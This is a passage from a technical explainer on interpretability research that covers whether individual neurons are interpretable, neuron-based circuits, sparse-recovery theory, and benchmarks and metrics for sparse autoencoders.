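ICA is therefore a more informative baseline for a wide dictionary than neurons are. Latents may beat neurons only because the neuron axes are the wrong ones, but if latents also beat a well-trained ICA, it is more likely that $d$ directions are too few. Interest in ICA has returned. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing units that researchers have found in language models, now lists an ICA Lens by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and co-workers. A fair rerun of the 2023 comparison would give ICA as much data as the autoencoders get.

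A neuron can also seem to have several unrelated meanings because the researcher lacks the concept that connects them. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics trying to interpret a direction that tracks entropy. The inputs that activate it would seem to have little in common, although the direction has a single meaning.

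### The cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that something like this had happened to the whole field. The essay returns to the most famous polysemantic neuron, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented the neuron as an example of the problem.

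Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face tapers to a point, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables and notes that the neuron ignores a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because it is harder to find a feature that also predicts the response to flames and snails than one that cats and cars merely share. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as what they share. This is a weaker claim than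 that the neuron detects only V shapes.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example. If he is right, this is more serious than the correction about the V shape, because superposition is useful only if the network can recover the features.

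Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. As a neuron develops during training, it acquires new triggers related to its old ones. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each new trigger resembles an existing one, whereas under superposition a network groups things that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. But a long enough chain of small resemblances can connect almost anything, so recursive generalization is hard to refute without watching the neuron during training. Cammarata did this with a retrained InceptionV1, following the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them start responding to things related to their existing triggers.

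Cammarata also changed the architecture of InceptionV1, which originally had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He added improvements that later designers had introduced for other reasons and kept the size and training data the same. He judged 99 to 100% of the new last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should mix concepts more arbitrarily, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Cammarata instead found neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network has several.

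This is his best evidence, but it comes from an image classifier. A network that sorts pictures into about a thousand categories may not have many more features than neurons, in which case it would gain little from superposition. A language model has to represent far more features. He also judged the legibility himself.

### Audits of language models

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in this kind of model can output negative as well as positive values, and he counts the two ends of a neuron's range, called poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

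That choice affects what the 90% means. Suppose a neuron represents one feature when its activation is positive and an unrelated feature when it is negative. It counts as two clean poles, although in the older usage it is a polysemantic neuron. It is also the smallest case of superposition, because two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. So even if every pole were clean, a layer could have up to twice as many features as neurons.

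Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on thresholds. Weak activations include loosely related material, so a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, based on relatively small samples. Some apparent exceptions were caused by faults in the tools. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool examined only the preceding text, while the neuron's activation often predicted that the next word would be "boat". In *I Can See Everything*, his review of the essay, thezvi quotes another case, a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

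He also went back to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. In 2023 he had started an OpenAI project that used a language model to explain GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, and the team found only 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, and the criterion is a larger source of uncertainty. The network is the same in both audits, so the whole increase comes from better tools and a different standard of success, and the two percentages do not measure the same thing. Thezvi makes a similar complaint about comparing 1.7% with 90%.

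Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, also objected to the standard. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

His other objection would hold even if every label were right. Hindustan Times reports that he worries people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that their understanding is complete. In the newspaper's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A direction across many neurons is meant to capture this kind of combination, so a list of individually readable neurons could leave out features that a dictionary would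 find.

### Tests of neuron descriptions

A more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP blocks on each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The strongest 7.8% of activations were therefore enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

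Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations by which parts of the network drive the neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Nanda's complaint applies less to this grouping than to a judgment that a set of texts has something in common, because the grouping depends on connections inside the network. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

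Research agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient test, since even an overly broad description would rule out most random text. Predicting activations token by token is harder. On passages that activate a neuron strongly, the predicted values undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing it. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult if the description misidentifies what activates the neuron.

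Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" for two unrelated inputs, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

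That figure does not improve on Cammarata's, because the John neuron counts as clean by its output but mixed by its input. It also depends on how well one can read a neuron's output, since a neuron looks cleaner than it is if the readout misses a second concept. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which estimates what an internal vector represents from how small changes at that layer affect later computation, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add noise to the average, and they built an improved version of the lens.

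### Circuits made of neurons

Readable units are more useful if a few of them are enough to explain a behaviour. Researchers had reported that explaining a behaviour takes many neurons but far fewer latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of that gap to comparing the wrong things.

An MLP block multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix to produce a shorter vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the entries of this shorter vector as the "neurons". Each entry mixes the activations of all the neurons, and nothing in the architecture favours the vector's axes. The activations before the matrix do have favoured axes, because the network applies its nonlinearity to each one separately.

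Arora and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The metric $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. To test a candidate circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also checked the reverse, that fixing the circuit's own units destroys the preference.

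Circuits built from the activations before the matrix were about 100 times smaller than those built from the outputs after it, but still somewhat larger than circuits of latents. The remaining difference in size came from how the units were chosen. The usual method estimates each unit's importance from several noisy gradient calculations. Arora's group instead used a method that needs only one calculation on a linearised copy of the network, and still tested the chosen circuits on the original model. Circuits of about 200 neurons then gave near-perfect results, which made them as sparse as circuits built from autoencoders with an expansion factor of 8. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

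Neuron circuits also have no reconstruction error. A circuit of latents leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, though in this comparison the latent circuits could include that remainder as an extra, uninterpreted unit. But agreement in short template sentences is an easy task, and a small circuit may still be hard to interpret. On a harder task, where the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that handled individual steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

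The practical results are more mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### Neurons as an overcomplete dictionary

It may seem that if Cammarata is right, overcomplete dictionaries were a mistake. That doesn't follow, because the same neurons can be a basis in one space and an overcomplete set in another. As Shone and Dunlap point out, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If $n$ is the number of neurons in an MLP layer, the layer's output, apart from any constant bias, is

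$$a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n,$$

where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $w_i$ is its output vector. A sparse autoencoder's decoder has the same form, with latents in place of neurons.

Transformers usually have several times more neurons in an MLP layer than dimensions in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer (307,200 across 48 layers) and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Qwen3-32B's published configuration gives 25,600 neurons per layer and 5,120 dimensions, so each layer has five neuron output directions for every dimension. If these directions span the space, they form an overcomplete dictionary with an expansion factor of 5 that reproduces the layer's output exactly without any further training.

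If most of these neurons do have one job each, a single layer writes over 20,000 distinguishable things into 5,120 dimensions, which would support the claim that a network represents more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Cammarata's argument is about a different space, which has an axis for each neuron. He denies that the network needs to pack unrelated features together there. So his claim is much more relevant to whether researchers need to learn a separate dictionary than to whether directions outnumber dimensions.

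A learned dictionary would still have some advantages. MLP neurons do not account for what attention heads add to the residual stream, or for the initial token vectors. A description in terms of neurons is also long. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so by the last one about 1.6 million neurons have contributed to the residual stream. If one could ignore 92.2% of them, as in the other Qwen model, about 128,000 would remain for every token, whereas a sparse autoencoder typically uses tens or hundreds of latents. Arora's circuits are much shorter because they explain one behaviour at a time.

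In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable. For the residual stream, he still expects to need a learned method rather than neurons alone, probably one that looks for subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions.

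## When a sparse code in an overcomplete dictionary can be recovered

Suppose a layer's activation vectors are sparse sums of more than $d$ feature directions. Someone who knew the directions would still have to work out which are active on each input, and how strongly. Training a sparse autoencoder requires finding the directions too. Signal-processing researchers studied both problems before interpretability researchers did, and proved much sharper results about known directions than about unknown ones.

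### Null space and spark

If the $m$ directions are the columns of a matrix $D$, a code $z$ produces the activation vector $x = Dz$. If another code $z'$ produces the same vector, then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the difference between the codes lies in the *null space* of $D$, the set of weight lists that $D$ maps to zero. When the directions span the space, the null space has $m - d$ dimensions. For the three directions in the plane used earlier, it consists of the multiples of (0.6, 0.8, −1), so a single number $t$ was enough to list every code for (3, 4). For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, it has 3,100 dimensions.

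A sparse code is guaranteed to be unique only if the dictionary's null space contains no sparse nonzero vectors. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though not all the weights are. Every nonzero vector in the null space therefore has at least that many nonzero entries. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) derives a uniqueness test from this. Two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero weights each differ in at most $2k$ places, so they cannot produce the same vector if $2k$ is less than the spark.

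In the plane, any two of the three directions are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and only codes with one nonzero weight pass the test. This is why the point (2, 1), which needs two nonzero weights, had two equally sparse codes.

Most dictionaries have the largest spark possible. If the directions are drawn at random, any $d$ of them are linearly independent with probability 1, so the spark is $d + 1$. In 100 dimensions, every code with up to 50 nonzero weights is then unique, whether the dictionary has 3,200 directions or 3 million.

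Knowing that a code is unique is of limited use without a way to find it. Trying every set of 20 directions out of 3,200 would mean checking about $5 \times 10^{51}$ sets. Bruckstein and colleagues point out that computing the spark of a given dictionary is no easier.

Even when a vector has only one sparse code, a little noise can change which code is recovered. If two dictionary directions have a cosine similarity of 0.999, noise equal to 4.5% of a vector's length can turn 10 units of one into 10 units of the other. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) observe in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that finding sparse codes is unstable under noise in general, but they prove that it is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. This matters for neural networks because a dictionary never accounts for all the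 variation in the activation vectors, and whatever it leaves out acts as noise.

### What coherence guarantees

The coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two directions, is much easier to compute than the spark. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, used it to study which codes one can recover by minimising L1. If a vector has an exact code with

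$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

nonzero weights, that code is the only one so sparse, and it also has the smallest L1 of all exact codes. Minimising L1 is a standard problem that computers solve efficiently.

The same condition is enough for *orthogonal matching pursuit*, a greedy method, to recover the code. The method computes the inner product of the vector with every direction in the dictionary and selects the direction whose inner product has the largest absolute value. It then fits the weights of all the directions selected so far by least squares, subtracts the fitted sum from the original vector, and repeats the procedure on the remainder.

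The condition comes from adding up the worst possible interference. Suppose $k$ features are active and the strongest has strength $a$. The other $k - 1$ features can reduce its readout by at most $(k-1)\mu a$, while the readout along an inactive direction can reach at most $k\mu a$. The method always picks an active direction if $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

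Recovery often succeeds for codes this guarantee doesn't cover. For example, a dictionary in four dimensions might contain five directions, the four axes $v_1, \dots, v_4$ and $v_5 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Any four are linearly independent, so the spark is 5 and all codes with up to two nonzero weights are unique. The coherence is 0.5, so the guarantee covers only codes with one nonzero weight. The vector (5, 4, 0, 0) has a code with two, $5v_1 + 4v_2$, and its readouts along the five directions are 5, 4, 0, 0 and 4.5. Matching pursuit selects $v_1$ and subtracts $5v_1$, leaving (0, 4, 0, 0). The readout is now 4 along $v_2$ and only 2 along $v_5$, so matching pursuit selects $v_2$ and recovers the code exactly. Minimising L1 gives the same answer.

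The gap between the coherence and spark criteria widens with dimension. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the Welch bound puts the coherence at 0.098 or more, so coherence guarantees recovery only up to $k = 5$, even for the best possible dictionary. For random directions, whose worst overlap is nearly 0.5, the guarantee covers only $k = 1$. Bruckstein and colleagues note that coherence can guarantee recovery for only about $\sqrt{d}/2$ active directions, compared with $d/2$ for the spark. In 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt{d}/2$ is 32, and many sparse autoencoders for language models use more latents than that on each token.

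### Typical dictionaries do much better

The coherence condition treats every overlap as if it were the largest one, and as if all the interference pointed the same way. Among random directions, most overlaps are much smaller than the largest, and their effects partly cancel. The theory of compressed sensing, which is about reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, replaces coherence with a condition called *restricted isometry*. It requires that for every sufficiently sparse code $z$, the vector $Dz$ has nearly the same length as $z$ itself. Under a suitable version of this condition, minimising L1 recovers every code with up to $k$ nonzero weights exactly. Suitable random dictionaries satisfy it with high probability when

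$$d \ge C\,k \log(m/k)$$

for some constant $C$. So the dictionary has to be typical, but the codes don't.

A counting argument makes the formula plausible. There are roughly $(m/k)^k$ ways to choose which directions are active, so identifying the right choice takes on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ bits, which the $d$ numbers in the activation vector must encode. Because the width $m$ appears only inside the logarithm, making a dictionary ten times wider requires far fewer extra dimensions than making ten times as many features active.

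A linear readout needs many more dimensions than a method that searches for a sparse code. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Garg and co-workers that the required dimension grows nearly as $k^2$ if one fixed matrix must read back all the features, within a fixed error, whichever $k$ of them are active. Doubling the number of active features multiplies this dimension by about four, whereas it at most doubles $k\log(m/k)$. The quadratic bound is for the worst combination of active features, so a linear readout may need fewer dimensions on average.

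These results apply to a trained network only if its feature directions satisfy the relevant condition, which nobody can check while the directions are unknown.

### What a single pass misses

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes all its readouts at once and applies a simple rule to them, without searching. Suppose its rows are the five directions above and it keeps the two largest readouts. For (5, 4, 0, 0) it keeps $v_1$ at 5 and $v_5$ at 4.5, and drops $v_2$, which is present. The decoder then returns (7.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25), with a squared error of 18.25 on a vector whose squared length is 41. Matching pursuit avoided this mistake because it subtracted $v_1$ before choosing the next direction.

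No single set of encoder weights can give the exact feature strengths for every sparse combination, although other weights could do so for this vector. To give the exact strength of feature $i$ when another feature $j$ is also active, latent $i$ must have a weight vector perpendicular to $v_j$, because otherwise its activation would change with the strength of $j$. If feature $i$ can occur with any of the others, the weight vector must be perpendicular to all $m - 1$ of their directions. In an overcomplete dictionary these directions usually span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and a latent with zero weights cannot respond to feature $i$.

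O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. They consider features of which up to $K \ge 2$ can be active together, in a space with enough dimensions for compressed sensing to recover them. An encoder made of one matrix and a nonlinearity still cannot recover every code. The difference between its codes and the best ones that an unrestricted search could find is the *amortisation gap*. (The encoder amortises the cost of searching, because training pays once for a rule that then works quickly on every input.)

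The theorem shows that a gap exists, but not that it is large. It also requires the encoder to recover every possible sparse code, so it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that such encoders work for particular distributions of codes. To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They trained encoders to predict the true codes, and encoders with extra hidden layers overtook the standard one once they had enough computation. On GPT-2 activations, the more complex encoders could also produce more interpretable latents. One can instead keep a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replace its encoder with an optimisation for each input, but this takes more computation per input.

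### Learning the dictionary as well

When the directions are unknown, they can be recovered at best up to order and scale, because the data stay the same if the dictionary is reordered or if a direction's length is doubled and its weights are halved. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) therefore defines a dataset as having a *unique sparse coding* if every other way of writing it with at most $k$ nonzero weights per vector is the same up to order and scale.

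Under two conditions, any method that reconstructs the data perfectly with $k$-sparse codes, using a dictionary as wide as the true one, has provably found the true directions. The true dictionary must map different $k$-sparse codes to different vectors, which is the spark condition again, and the data must include enough examples of every possible set of $k$ active features.

The geometry for $k = 2$ shows why. Vectors in which only features 1 and 2 are active lie in one plane, and vectors in which only features 1 and 3 are active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1. The method needs several vectors from each plane to identify that plane, and it needs pairs of planes that share exactly one feature.

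If features 1 and 2 always occur together, no such pair of planes exists. Suppose their strengths are $a$ and $b$. With $u_1 = 2v_1 - v_2$ and $u_2 = 2v_2 - v_1$,

$$a\,v_1 + b\,v_2 = \frac{2a+b}{3}\,u_1 + \frac{a+2b}{3}\,u_2.$$

Both descriptions are exact and use two positive weights, so reconstruction error and L0 cannot distinguish the true one. An L1 penalty can distinguish between them, but it tends to favour the pair of directions that encloses the data most narrowly, which may not be the true pair. If $a$ and $b$ are always in the same proportion, the data contain only one direction, and a single latent describes it perfectly.

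More activation vectors of the same kind would not help, but other evidence might, such as a later layer responding to only one of the features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 theorem by Liu for recovering overcomplete directions inside a function when the researcher can choose the inputs and observe the outputs. Training a dictionary on stored activations does not provide that access.

A weaker dependence, in which one feature never occurs without another, also interferes with recovery. If "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog", a latent for the sum of their two directions can represent a retriever with one nonzero weight instead of two. The code is sparser, but it uses the wrong direction for "golden retriever", which is one way feature absorption arises.

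The theorem assumes more data than can be collected for a dictionary of realistic size. With five directions and $k = 2$, there are ten possible pairs, and three random vectors from each pair are enough, for a total of 30. With 3,200 directions and $k = 20$, the same formula, $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$, gives about $10^{53}$ vectors, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors. The formula gives a sufficient number, and far fewer vectors may be enough, but some combinations of 20 features will never occur in language.

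Later work by Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxes some of the conditions. It allows for noise and shows that some or all of the true directions can be recoverable even if the spark condition fails or the assumed dictionary is too large. The result for dictionaries that are too large matters most here, because researchers choose the width without knowing the number of features.

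### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

The uniqueness theorem applies to methods that reconstruct the data perfectly, which a sparse autoencoder usually doesn't do. Recent theoretical work instead examines what the autoencoder's training objective favours.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) derives a closed-form solution for an autoencoder trained on features in superposition, assuming that each feature is zero with the same probability $S$. The solution estimates each feature by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction, so it recovers the features as $S$ approaches 1. In general, though, some features come out too weak and others disappear.

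The earlier example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees shows both failures. A ReLU readout is exact there when one feature is active, but not when two are. Each pair of directions has an overlap of −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its strength from the other's readout. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.6, their readouts are 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so both features shrink. If feature 2 has strength 0.4 instead, its readout is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero. Shrinking can also change which feature appears strongest.

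As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions of the activation vector that mix many features. They report better recovery on artificial data and also tested the method on language and vision models. On a real model, one has to use a proxy, such as variance, to estimate how mixed each dimension is.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a wider family of methods with separate encoder and decoder weights. They assume that features are non-negative, equally sparse and nearly perpendicular, with overlaps no larger than $\epsilon$. If there are at least as many latents as features, a ReLU autoencoder that uses the true feature directions in both its encoder and decoder has an error on the order of $\epsilon^2$. As the sparsity $S$ approaches 1, the loss is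 close to its minimum exactly when the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs each feature that appears alone.

This condition doesn't ensure that the latents match the features. The ReLU autoencoder that copies its input, with two latents for each dimension, also reconstructs every feature perfectly when that feature appears alone. Excluding it requires a sparsity limit, such as allowing only one active latent. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Tang and co-workers shows that the objective can fail to identify the features.

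Training can also get stuck. Tang and colleagues consider two features and two latents, where only the latent with the larger readout can be active. If the first latent has the larger readout for both features, the second is never active. The first settles on a weighted average of the two feature directions, and small changes to the encoder don't alter which latent is active, so gradient descent cannot escape. This gives one reason resetting dead latents, as Bricken and colleagues did, can help.

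Both theories rely on extreme sparsity, and a value of $S$ close to 1 does not guarantee it. The approximation used by Tang and colleagues requires that features are usually active alone, which depends on the average number active, $F(1 - S)$. They argue that the approximation is effectively exact because $S$ is close to 1 in real networks. But with 3,200 features and $S = 0.99375$, an average of 20 are active at once, and an input with only one is extremely rare. For roughly nine in ten of the inputs with any active feature to have just one, the average would have to be about 0.2, which requires $S$ to be about 0.99994.

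### Tests on artificial data

Researchers can check recovery on artificial data, where the true features are known. Earlier tests typically used dictionaries with an expansion factor of about 2, much lower than is common in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a factor of 32.

They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active independently with probability 0.00625, so 20 were active on average, with strengths drawn from a log-normal distribution around 1. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, and gave them the correct width, 3,200, and the correct average L0, 20, neither of which is known for a real model. A Matryoshka autoencoder must reconstruct its input from its first few latents alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary.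 For each true feature, they found the latent direction with the highest cosine similarity to it.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three methods recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

An explained variance of 0.67 may sound like substantial learning, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the dictionary consists of 3,200 random directions and has had no training at all. For any vector $x$ of length 1, the 20 directions closest to it have an average squared cosine similarity of about 0.08. Add up these 20 directions, each weighted by its readout. The parts along $x$ sum to $20 \times 0.08 = 1.6$. The remaining parts point in unrelated directions, and their sum has a squared length of about $1.6 \times 0.92$. After rescaling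 the sum to fit $x$ as well as possible, the explained variance is

$$\frac{1.6}{1.6 + 0.92} \approx 0.63.$$

So a dictionary that contains no information about the features would do nearly as well as the three trained ones, because with so many directions to choose from, some set of 20 will always fit fairly well. In separate experiments, Korznikov's group also tried random directions on real activations.

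They suggest that TopK succeeded because its fixed limit leaves less freedom to find alternative codes. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause. The fixed limit doesn't match these data especially well, since only about 9% of the inputs have exactly 20 active features.

In a more realistic version, the features occurred at different rates, from about 6% of inputs for the most common to 3 in a million for the rarest, again with 20 active on average. All four designs now had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

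This is worse if one counts features than if one counts how often they occur. With this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. If TopK found exactly that 43%, the features it missed would account for little more than 1% of activations. Missing them may be acceptable when summarising what a network usually does, but not when looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

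*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark in which features are related to each other. Some form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a general one is, and at most one of several siblings can be active. Others tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using a dictionary with fewer entries than there are true features, because they expect dictionaries for language models to be too narrow in the same way.

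| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Activation dimension $d$ | 100 | 768 |
| True features $F$ | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Average number active $k$ | 20 | 34 |
| $k \ln(F/k)$ divided by $d$ | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Width $m$ | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Relations between features | none | hierarchy, exclusion, correlation |

No design was perfect on the benchmark. The latents of Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best, although these autoencoders reconstructed poorly. They were among the designs that failed in the experiment by Korznikov's group. The difference may come from the benchmark's hierarchies, which suit a design that puts general concepts first. The benchmark comparison did not include plain TopK, the most successful design on the unstructured data, so the two studies don't establish an overall ranking.

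On this benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders that select latents one at a time by matching pursuit. These reconstructed the data better without learning the true features, apparently because the search exploited accidental overlaps between directions. A search gives better codes than a single pass when the dictionary is right, but while the dictionary is still being learned, a stronger search can reconstruct the data so well with a wrong dictionary that little error remains to drive a correction.

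Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard artificial data as a minimum test. They argue that if a method fails when activation vectors are sparse sums of directions by construction, one cannot expect it to work on a language model, where this is only a hypothesis. That is reasonable if the artificial problem is otherwise no harder than the real one, but the problem set by Korznikov's group may well be harder. The fourth row of the table gives the ratio of the dimensions that compressed sensing requires, leaving out the constant $C$, to those available. The ratio for the group's artificial data is 1.0, which is close to the limit even for a method that knows the directions. For one of the language-model autoencoders the group trained, with 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the ratio would be about 0.43 if the layer had as many features as the dictionary has latents. Ten times as many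 features would raise it only to about 0.59, though it would be higher if more than 160 features were actually active.

Training should also discourage such crowding, because a network's later layers have to read the features. In the earlier example, which had the same number of dimensions and features, a simple threshold on each readout gave about 400 false alarms for 20 real features. Data built from random directions is not shaped by this pressure. That three designs failed on such data is therefore weak evidence that they fail on language models, but strong evidence that explained variance cannot show whether they succeed.

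The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is less crowded, and it reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the mismatch between reconstruction and the quality of latents. Part of this agreement is by design. They included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had linked both to problems in sparse autoencoders. A good score would be less likely to carry over to a real model than a bad one, because the benchmark has no circular or curved features and its list of true features is complete.

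## Reconstruction fidelity against interpretability as width and sparsity vary

Researchers can't count how many of a language model's true features a dictionary has found, so they use indirect measures to help choose its width and sparsity. Some of these assess fidelity, which is how well the reconstruction can replace the original activation vector. Others assess interpretability, which is how well a person or another model can describe what each latent responds to. A setting that improves one can worsen the other.

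### Measures of fidelity

With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation vector, the formula for explained variance is

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

Some papers report only the fraction on the right, the *normalised error*, where 0 means perfect reconstruction. Neither number depends on how the network uses the activation vector. A direction that varies little contributes little to the explained variance, even if later layers rely on it heavily.

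For this reason, researchers also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation vector and record how much its loss rises. (A language model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.) Bricken and colleagues put the rise on a scale by comparing it with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

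Their dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79%, so the reconstructions did 21% as much damage as deleting the layer's activations altogether.

The percentage of loss recovered depends on how much the deletion harms the model. Zeroing the residual stream in the middle of a deep model removes everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. It also reports that pretraining a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstructions would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Both figures describe the same autoencoder, but only the second gives an idea of how much ability the model loses.

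### Measures of interpretability

An automated interpretability score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts the latent's activations. A good description needs high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of text matching the description that activates the latent, and recall is the share of the latent's activations that the description covers.

The OpenAI team warns that one widely used score depends mostly on recall. In its example, the description "stop" earns a high score for a unit that activates only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". If "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and 50 of those follow "don't" or "can't", the description has a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%.

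The problem grows with width because latents in a wider dictionary tend to be more specific, so a description is more likely to be too broad. The descriptions may be getting worse even if the average score stays level as width increases.

### The two controls

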